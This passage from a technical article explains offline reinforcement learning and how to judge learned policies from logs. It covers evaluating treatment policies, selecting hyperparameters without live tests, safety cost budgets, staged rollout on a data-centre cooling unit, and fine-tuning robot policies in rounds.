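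The interval for all stays just includes zero, so the stronger evidence comes from the smaller group. A reduction of 0.52 percentage points in 6,805 stays is about 35 fewer deaths, and 1.58 points in 2,152 stays is about 34, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the two states where the policy's choice differs from that of most doctors. Patients in these states were older and had signs of both excess fluid and mild kidney trouble. Hidden confounding could make the drug look better than it is if doctors tended to withhold it from patients who were more likely to die for reasons not in the record. Lee and colleagues chose their measurements with a clinician to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that some confounding may remain and call for prospective studies.

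Their result shows where a trial would be most efficient. A randomised trial of all patients would need about 65,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the estimated effect. A trial restricted to the group that includes the two states would need about 3,700, fewer than this one hospital sees in two years.

At least one learned treatment policy has been used to treat patients, in a feasibility trial reported in 2023. The policy set insulin doses for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes, but the trial was too small to show whether it improves long-term health. Perera, Lee, Zhang and their colleagues all judged their policies only on past records, so the lower death rates they report for sepsis and breathlessness are still predictions that no randomised trial has tested.

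### Why live tuning flatters published results

Off-policy evaluation also matters when choosing the learner's settings, before the final check. Published results usually come from settings tuned in a simulator, as do Omi and colleagues' rankings.

Reporting the best test score among many policies inflates results in two ways. First, suppose 20 settings produce policies whose true scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of them will average about 79, but a team that cannot test them and picks one at random will average 60. Second, tests are noisy. If all 20 policies have a true score of 60 and a single test has a standard deviation of 10, the best result will still average about 79, but the policy that produced it will average 60 when retested.

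Jackson and colleagues designed a protocol that makes the cost of tuning visible:

1. Draw random settings from the method's fixed ranges and train a policy with each. They trained 20.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the scores.
3. Pick eight policies at random and simulate a tuning session, in which each test reveals one stored score. The next policy to test is the one with the highest average so far plus a bonus for having had few tests.
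4. After each test, note the true average of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat the session 500 times with different draws, and plot the average result against the number of tests.

More testing did not always lead to a better choice of policy. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, some ReBRAC policies scored lower on average than others but higher in their best episodes. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. The chance of choosing a distractor rose as more candidates received their first test. A team that runs each candidate once and keeps the one with the highest score may therefore end up with an erratic policy.

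The protocol makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it needs a simulator, so a team with one log and no live tests can't use it to choose which policy to run.

### Choosing settings from the log alone

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposed ranking the candidates by FQE. Ranking is easier than estimating returns, since an error that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their order. But the errors are seldom equal, because FQE tends to be least reliable for the policies that move furthest from the data. FQE may also overrate the same actions as the critic used to train the policy. The 2026 study of language-model treatment policies averages three FQE models, trained separately from the critic that selects treatments. The FQE models and the critic still learn from similar records, however, so they may share errors. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues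 (2025) note in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that FQE substantially overestimated returns in several of the original paper's tests, and that its own settings had needed live tuning.

Fellows and colleagues propose two methods that use only the logged data. The first, SOReL, trains an ensemble of dynamics models, then trains a policy with memory in simulations from all of them. SOReL forecasts the real return as the median return over many simulated episodes, and the spread of those returns indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

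The models have settings too, so SOReL first tunes these on a quantity called the posterior information loss:

loss = average of [ (error of the ensemble's mean)² + (variance between the models) ] / (2 × noise variance)

Suppose the noise in the cooling unit's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the ensemble's mean prediction is off by 0.3 °C, and the models differ from each other by 0.1 °C. The two parts are 0.18 from the prediction error and 0.02 from the disagreement between models. The models agree much more closely than their accuracy justifies, so the forecast would be overconfident. SOReL searches for settings that make the total small and the two parts roughly equal, then picks the policy settings with the highest forecast return.

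The loss also limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one, but the limit is loose. If the loss is 0.001 for every policy and γ = 0.99, the guarantee still allows a shortfall 62% as large as the maximum possible. In practice, the engineer can measure prediction error only on recorded actions, and a model that is accurate on those may still be wrong about what happens under the new policy.

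In simulation, the forecasts were much more accurate than FQE's. The average error in the predicted return was 120 for a running robot, compared with 470 for FQE, and 70 for a hopping robot, compared with 550. The figure for the running robot includes only the batch sizes at which the two parts of the loss were balanced. Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets themselves to give broad coverage, which a log from a single controller would not have.

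The second method, TOReL, uses the same forecasts to choose settings for other learners, such as IQL, ReBRAC, MOPO and MOReL. For this purpose, the forecast only has to rise and fall with the real return. It had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real returns in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In the ten tasks where TOReL could be compared with other methods, it achieved such a correlation six times, FQE four times, and doubly robust estimates and importance sampling once each. With ReBRAC, a live tuning program needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps to match TOReL's choice on four datasets, and never matched it on a fifth. On a cooling unit that acts every five minutes, those steps would take between 17 and 125 days.

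In the other ten of the 28 tasks, the correlation was weak or could have been due to chance, and a team without live tests would not know whether its own task was like these. Agreement between TOReL, FQE and an importance-sampling estimate with a reasonably large effective sample size is better evidence than any one of them, although hidden confounding would bias all three in the same direction.

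## Setting safety limits and using a few real trials

A policy that passes every check on the recorded data must still eventually run on the real system. Before then, the team should decide how much harm it will accept and how many live trials it can run.

### A budget for harm

So far the cooling example has charged a penalty for warm air, so enough saved energy could always justify overheated servers. A team that doesn't want this trade can record harm separately, as a *cost*, and limit it:

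maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the budget. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets up the problem this way, as a constrained Markov decision process. For the cooling unit, the cost could be 1 for every five-minute step with the aisle above 27 °C. Without discounting, a budget of 2 per day allows an average of ten minutes a day above that temperature.

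Many algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty but adjust its weight λ during training. The learner maximises r − λc, and after each update

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (estimated cost − d))

If the current policy's estimated cost is 5 steps a day and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3. It keeps rising until the estimate falls to 2. The engineer can therefore set the limit directly instead of guessing which penalty would achieve it. Changing the limit usually means retraining, but *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, 2025) presents a policy that can adapt to different limits.

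A batch learner has to estimate costs from the log, so extrapolation errors affect its cost estimates too. Because it looks for actions with high rewards and low costs, it favours actions whose cost it underestimates. A pessimistic learner therefore uses the low end of the estimates for rewards but the high end for costs. Suppose the budget is 2 steps above the limit, and five networks predict that switching off the fan will lead to 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 such steps. The average is 2, which is within the budget, but the highest estimate is four times the budget.

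A limit on the average can also allow rare but severe failures. A policy that overheats the aisle for two steps every day has the same average as one that causes no trouble for 99 days and then overheats it for 200 steps, or almost 17 hours, on the next. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and model the extreme outcomes directly, using the branch of statistics that deals with rare events. Their method needs some data on such outcomes, which a small log may not contain.

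In some states, every action breaks the limit. If the aisle is already at 28 °C, every fan speed violates it for at least a moment, so the constraint doesn't help the learner choose one. *Divide and Conquer*, by Zhu, Ying and Wei, handles such states separately. Its method, SEVPO (selective value learning and policy optimization), uses pessimistic estimates of safety cost to identify the safe states, where it maximises reward within the limit. In all other states it ignores reward and looks for the way back to safety with the lowest safety cost, which for the hot aisle probably means full fan speed. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) had already made a similar split in FISOR, one of the methods in Zhan and colleagues' cooling tests. FISOR also generates several candidate actions and carries out the one with the lowest estimated risk.

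Zhu and colleagues report that SEVPO outperformed earlier safe batch methods on datasets of varying quality. They also used it to train a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot from recorded data alone. The boundary between safe and unsafe states comes from learned cost estimates, so it can be wrong where the data are sparse, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method's safety guarantees as strict.

### When the log contains no accidents

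The data usually include few dangerous situations, because careful operators avoid them. If the aisle never passes 27 °C in the 8,640 rows of the cooling log, every recorded cost is zero, just as it would be if the machine could not overheat. A network trained on these rows will predict zero cost for everything, even switching off the fan. An ensemble doesn't help, because all its networks learn to predict the same zero.

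Near misses can supply some of the missing information. An engineer can replace the yes-or-no cost with the margin below the limit, which is 0.5 °C for a row at 26.5 °C. The network can then learn that slower fans reduce the margin. Predicting what happens at 28 °C is still extrapolation, but the prediction now follows a measured trend.

The learner can also treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous until there is evidence that they are safe. This works like CQL, but it raises the cost estimates of unrecorded actions instead of lowering their value estimates. The policy then stays close to the recorded actions, which makes sense if those actions were safe, but it also rules out actions that would be both safe and better. Engineers can set hard rules, such as a minimum fan speed, without any accident data.

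### Changing the old policy only where the counts allow

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, makes this closeness to the old policy explicit. For states that can be counted, it works as follows:

1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state, and choose a threshold N.
2. If an action has fewer than N rows, give it exactly the probability it had under the old policy.
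3. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N rows.
4. Estimate the values again under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 visits to 24 °C. The old controller ran the fan at 80% in 800 of them, at 60% in 190 and at full speed in 10. With N = 50, full speed has too few rows to judge, so the new policy still chooses it 1% of the time. If the 60% setting has a higher estimated value than the 80% setting, the new policy chooses 60% in all other cases. With N = 200, only the 80% setting has enough rows, so the policy doesn't change.

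A learner that penalises rarely recorded actions would probably drop full speed. SPIBB keeps using it as often as the old policy did, because the old policy's overall performance is known. A milder version lets the learner reduce the probability of a rare action but never raise it.

SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. The theory usually requires a threshold N far higher than a real log can meet, so in practice the team has to choose N. The method also needs the old policy's probabilities and, with 50 sensors, a substitute for counting. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same aim with learned value functions and a cost limit. They train the policy against two adversarial critics so that it can improve on any reference policy,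 even when the data cover little else.

### The first weeks on the live system

Neither cost estimates nor counts can rule out a faulty sensor feed or a mistake in the software. A team can find such problems cheaply by giving the policy control in stages:

1. *Silent running.* The policy receives live data and records what it would do while the old controller stays in charge.
2. *Advice.* An operator sees each recommendation and decides whether to follow it.
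3. *A narrow range.* The policy acts by itself but stays close to the old controller's setting, for example within five percentage points of its fan speed. The old controller takes over if a reading approaches its limit.
4. *Wider use.* The team extends the range, the hours or the number of machines one step at a time.

Silent running shows how the policy reacts to real signals. In the DIII-D experiment, the live measurements were much noisier than the profiles used for training. A silent test could have shown how the noise changed the policy's commands, but not what those commands would do to the plasma.

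When the policy only gives advice, operators can draw on their own knowledge and may reject a recommendation because of something the log omits, such as a large computing job due at noon. However, the results of accepted advice are not a fair measure of the policy, because operators may accept it mostly when conditions are easy. Google also used an advice stage in its data centres, where staff reviewed a program's recommendations before Google let a later version control the cooling directly.

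The threshold for handing back control depends on how quickly conditions can worsen. If the aisle can warm by at most 1 °C per step, the old controller must take over at 26 °C to keep the temperature below 27 °C. If its response takes one more step to work, it must take over at 25 °C. The aisle normally runs at 24 to 25 °C, so the policy would have little room to act, and the team might want to install faster sensors before improving the policy.

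A policy's ability to recover from disturbances is also worth testing separately, preferably in a simulator. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, forced a simulated robot's gripper open after it had picked up an object, then disturbed the arm again near its destination. In their example, a policy trained only by imitation failed, while one trained on recorded data to reach intermediate goals recovered and finished the task.

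Widening the policy's control in stages, as the operator in Zhan and colleagues' study did, limits the damage from an early mistake, but someone still has to decide how long each stage should last.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose harm occurs with probability p in each run. The chance of n runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n that gives

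upper bound ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to a cooling unit with one independent run per day:

| Runs without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1 month |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 82 years |

A single accident during the test raises the number of runs needed for the last row to about 47,000. Even a policy that causes harm only once in 30,000 runs, a third of the allowed rate, has a 63% chance of at least one accident during the test.

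The runs also have to be independent and representative. The 288 decisions that a cooling unit makes in one day do not count as 288 runs, because the same weather and equipment affect them all. A winter without safety violations is little evidence that the policy will be safe in July. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the team updates the policy.

Running many machines in parallel shortens the wait, though few teams have as many as the 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Those robots completed 9,834 episodes in one day, so at that rate they would provide 30,000 runs in about three days if every robot used the same fixed policy.

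A backup controller can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose the policy needs rescuing in fewer than 1% of runs, and the backup fails in fewer than 1% of rescues. Multiplying the two rates shows that harm occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000. About 300 clean tests support each claim with 95% confidence, but the confidence that both are true is closer to 90%. The engineer has to test the backup in the kind of state from which the policy would need rescuing. If one broken temperature sensor misleads both controllers, they fail together and the two rates can no longer be multiplied.

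### Why performance can drop when live training begins

Live trials can improve a policy as well as test it. In online fine-tuning, a batch-trained policy continues training on new interaction, which can correct errors that the log alone would not reveal. But the policy's performance often drops at first before it improves.

One cause is the caution that protected the policy during batch training. In the earlier state with three actions, A is really worth 10, B is worth 12 and the unrecorded action C is worth 5. Suppose a pessimistic learner estimates B at 3 and the other two lower. B still ranks first, so the policy starts well. Then the learner tries C on the live system and receives 5. C now looks better than B, so the policy switches to C, the worst of the three actions, until new trials correct the estimate for B.

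Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, prevents this by stopping CQL's penalty from lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of the behaviour policy. That value is 10.4 in this state, so B's estimate stays at about 10.4 or higher. C's estimate may start near 10.4 too, but a live result of 5 now lowers it, and the policy keeps choosing B.

The new data are also scarce. If the learner adds 1,000 live rows to a log of 100,000 and draws 256 rows at random for each update, only two or three of them will be new on average. RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), from Ball and colleagues in 2023, takes half of each training sample from the log and half from the new rows. It also normalises the signals inside the critic, uses an ensemble, and makes many updates per live step. RLPD doesn't train on the log beforehand, so it has no good policy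 that live training could damage. But its first live actions are close to random, which makes it unsuitable where early mistakes are dangerous.

Warm-started reinforcement learning, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with the batch-trained policy and value estimates but discards the log. The sudden change of data could disrupt the estimates, so the policy first runs unchanged for several thousand steps to collect its own data before ordinary online training begins. This initial run can be slow, since 5,000 steps take 17 days on the cooling unit.

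None of these three methods limits harm while the policy explores. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* attributes safety violations partly to exploration that ignores costs, and proposes choosing exploratory actions within a cost bound. For robots that work from camera images, *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) guides fine-tuning with a learned dynamics model and estimates of which states the robot can safely reach. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also starts from an existing policy, because learning to be safe from scratch takes too many risky trials.

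### Choosing which policy to practise with

A team with several batch-trained policies must also divide its live trials among them. The policy that performs best at first may improve little with further training, and a weaker one may overtake it.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice in simulation. They trained 16 policies per task with four algorithms and various settings, then allowed a million live steps in total. These were split into 200 rounds, each with 4,000 steps for training and 1,000 for evaluation. Fine-tuned policies sometimes improved steadily, but others stalled or got worse after early progress. Even a different random start could change the outcome.

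Their method fits a straight line to each policy's latest scores and forecasts where it is heading. It then picks the policy with the smallest value of

(best score so far − forecast) / uncertainty of the forecast

Suppose the best score so far is 60. One policy has a forecast of 50 with an uncertainty of 5, so the ratio of its shortfall to its uncertainty is 10/5, or 2. Another has a forecast of 30 with an uncertainty of 20, so its ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. The second policy gets the next round of practice because its ratio is lower. A policy with a poor forecast can therefore get more practice if that forecast is uncertain enough.

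In the results, a score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the best policy that anyone could have obtained by knowing in advance how each would develop:

| How the team spends its live steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Runs a random batch-trained policy without practice | 16.3 |
| Runs the best batch-trained policy without practice | 28.6 |
| Divides practice equally among all 16 | 63.1 |
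| Gives all the practice to one random policy | 64.3 |
| Chooses a policy before each round | 82.3 |

Choosing actively produced a large gain, but the starting policies were unusually weak. On expert recordings of the hopping robot, the best of the 16 scored only 0.1. Better starting policies would gain less from practice. The method also did less well on tasks where no policy improved for a long time, because it used up its trials looking for one that would. A cooling unit could complete only about 21 rounds in a year, barely more than one for each of 16 policies, so there would be little data for a straight-line forecast.

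### π*0.6: training in rounds

Robots can practise much faster than a cooling unit, and their mistakes are often harmless. The company Physical Intelligence used this to improve a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Its training method, RECAP, alternates between live trials and batch learning. As *π*0.6* describes it, the procedure for each task is:

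1. Start from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task.
2. Run the policy on real robots. People label every episode as a success or a failure, and in some episodes an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
3. Add all the episodes to the data and train a value function to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
4. Retrain the policy with advantage conditioning, treating every human correction as a good action.
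5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

The reward is −1 for each step and a large negative number for a failed episode. A state 40 steps from success has a value of −40, and an action that wastes ten steps has an advantage of about −10. This reward encourages the policy to be fast as well as reliable. In each round, the team retrained from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, which helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

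Human corrections mainly fix large mistakes. Taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and experts cannot correct subtle faults such as a slightly slow movement. The policy learns to correct these from its own trials.

The table shows the results of two rounds on three tasks. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Live trials per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
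| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% higher throughput |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Twice the throughput |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding many kinds of laundry, live practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the policy after step 1. The finished policy made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, except on the varied laundry.

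Running too few trials can be misleading. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and rose only after the second, so a team that had time for only one round would have concluded that practice made the robot slower. If every attempt runs to the ten-minute limit, a round of 960 trials takes 160 robot-hours. Folding T-shirts took at most 17 robot-hours per round, or about four hours on four robots.

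The team also trained the policy on the same live data with other methods. Advantage weighting gave a reasonable success rate but a slow policy, and PPO barely improved on the starting point. RECAP still needs people to label episodes, reset the scene and sometimes intervene. It explores only through the policy's randomness and human corrections, so it is unlikely to discover a completely different way to do a task. A 90% success rate is useful for making coffee but would be far too low where each failure could injure someone.

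### Leaving the large policy unchanged

Retraining a model with billions of parameters is expensive and can damage skills it already has. Two methods from 2026 keep the large model unchanged and train a smaller component alongside it.

*Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) calls its method Q-Planning. The imitation policy proposes several short action sequences, and a separate Q-function scores them. The robot carries out a weighted average of the sequences, with weights proportional to exp(Q/λ). After each round, only the Q-function learns from the new episodes. Half of each training sample comes from the original demonstrations and half from live practice. The Q-function can learn from failures, which an imitation policy should not copy.

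The team tested it on two real tasks for a two-armed robot, with five rounds of 20 practice episodes each:

| Task | Imitation policy | With Q-function, before practice | After five rounds | Imitating successful episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Putting a card into a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

If each of these rates comes from 20 episodes, as the rates in the simulated tests do, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%. The gain over the original policy is still too large to be luck. But the initial gain may not come entirely from better choices. Values lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 1, so the best candidate gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst, and averaging many candidates may itself make the motion smoother. The later gain came from updating the Q-function alone.

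In ten simulated household tasks, Q-Planning's success rate rose from 93% to 99% over ten rounds. With the same number of live trials, imitating only successful episodes reached 93.5%, and choosing the highest-scoring proposal reached 95%. One method that trained an additional policy varied between 69% and 91%, and another collapsed. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, caution that some models with near-perfect scores on such benchmarks fail after small changes to the scene. The results on real tasks are therefore better evidence. Q-Planning cannot help if the imitation policy never proposes a successful action.

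In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a small actor modifies the large model's proposals instead of choosing among them. The large model compresses its observations into a short list of numbers that the small actor and critic learn from. A penalty keeps the actor's commands close to the large model's. After minutes to hours of practice, the success rate at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot became up to three times as fast on the hardest part of some tasks.

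### Continuous updates from 96 robots

RECAP and Q-Planning both collect a batch, retrain, and collect another. The 96-robot study updated its policy while the robots were working. After imitation training with human corrections, people only labelled episodes, reset the scene and monitored safety. For each failure, the program took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the episode ended and searched the successful episodes for similar moments. It then trained more often on the actions recorded at those moments, and never imitated the failed actions.

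The mean success rate on five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data. On phone packaging, where a robot puts a phone and its accessories into a box, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. The 98.3% comes from 118 successes in 120 trials, which gives a 95% interval of about 94% to 99.5%, so these trials provide little evidence about rare accidents.

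The search for moments like those before a failure was essential. With 16 training robots, the full method reached 86.7% success on phone packaging. When the researchers removed the search and trained evenly on all successful episodes, success fell to 64.2%, well below the starting policy's rate. A policy's own successes are evidently not always good training data, perhaps because most of them show situations it can already handle.

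The study's method also beat RECAP and the small actor of Xu and colleagues on all five tasks. On phone packaging, RECAP reached 75.0%, slightly less than the starting policy. However, RECAP had only one round in this comparison, and in Physical Intelligence's own box task its success rate was still rising in the second round. The small actor practised on a single robot.

Updating the policy more often did not always help. With 16 robots, success was 75.0% when a new policy was sent out every 100 training steps, 86.7% for every 500, and 80.0% for every 1,500. Each setting had 120 trials, so the difference between 86.7% and 80.0% could be chance.

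Continuous collection saved a lot of time. Robots finish at different speeds, and in the 96-robot run, faults interrupted part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The researchers calculated that waiting for every robot to finish an episode before each update would have produced only a third as many episodes. Collecting several hundred episodes per round, as in RECAP, wastes much less time than waiting after every episode. The team can also inspect a fixed policy before each release and build up a record of its clean runs. A few large rounds are therefore better for dangerous equipment, even if learning takes longer.

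The gains from sharing experience also depended on fleet size. With eight robots and the same practice time per robot, the final policy was worse than the starting one on both phone packaging and stool assembly. The researchers suspect that a small fleet collects too few successes to match the different ways the policy fails. A team with few robots should therefore keep the starting policy available and test each new version against it before switching.
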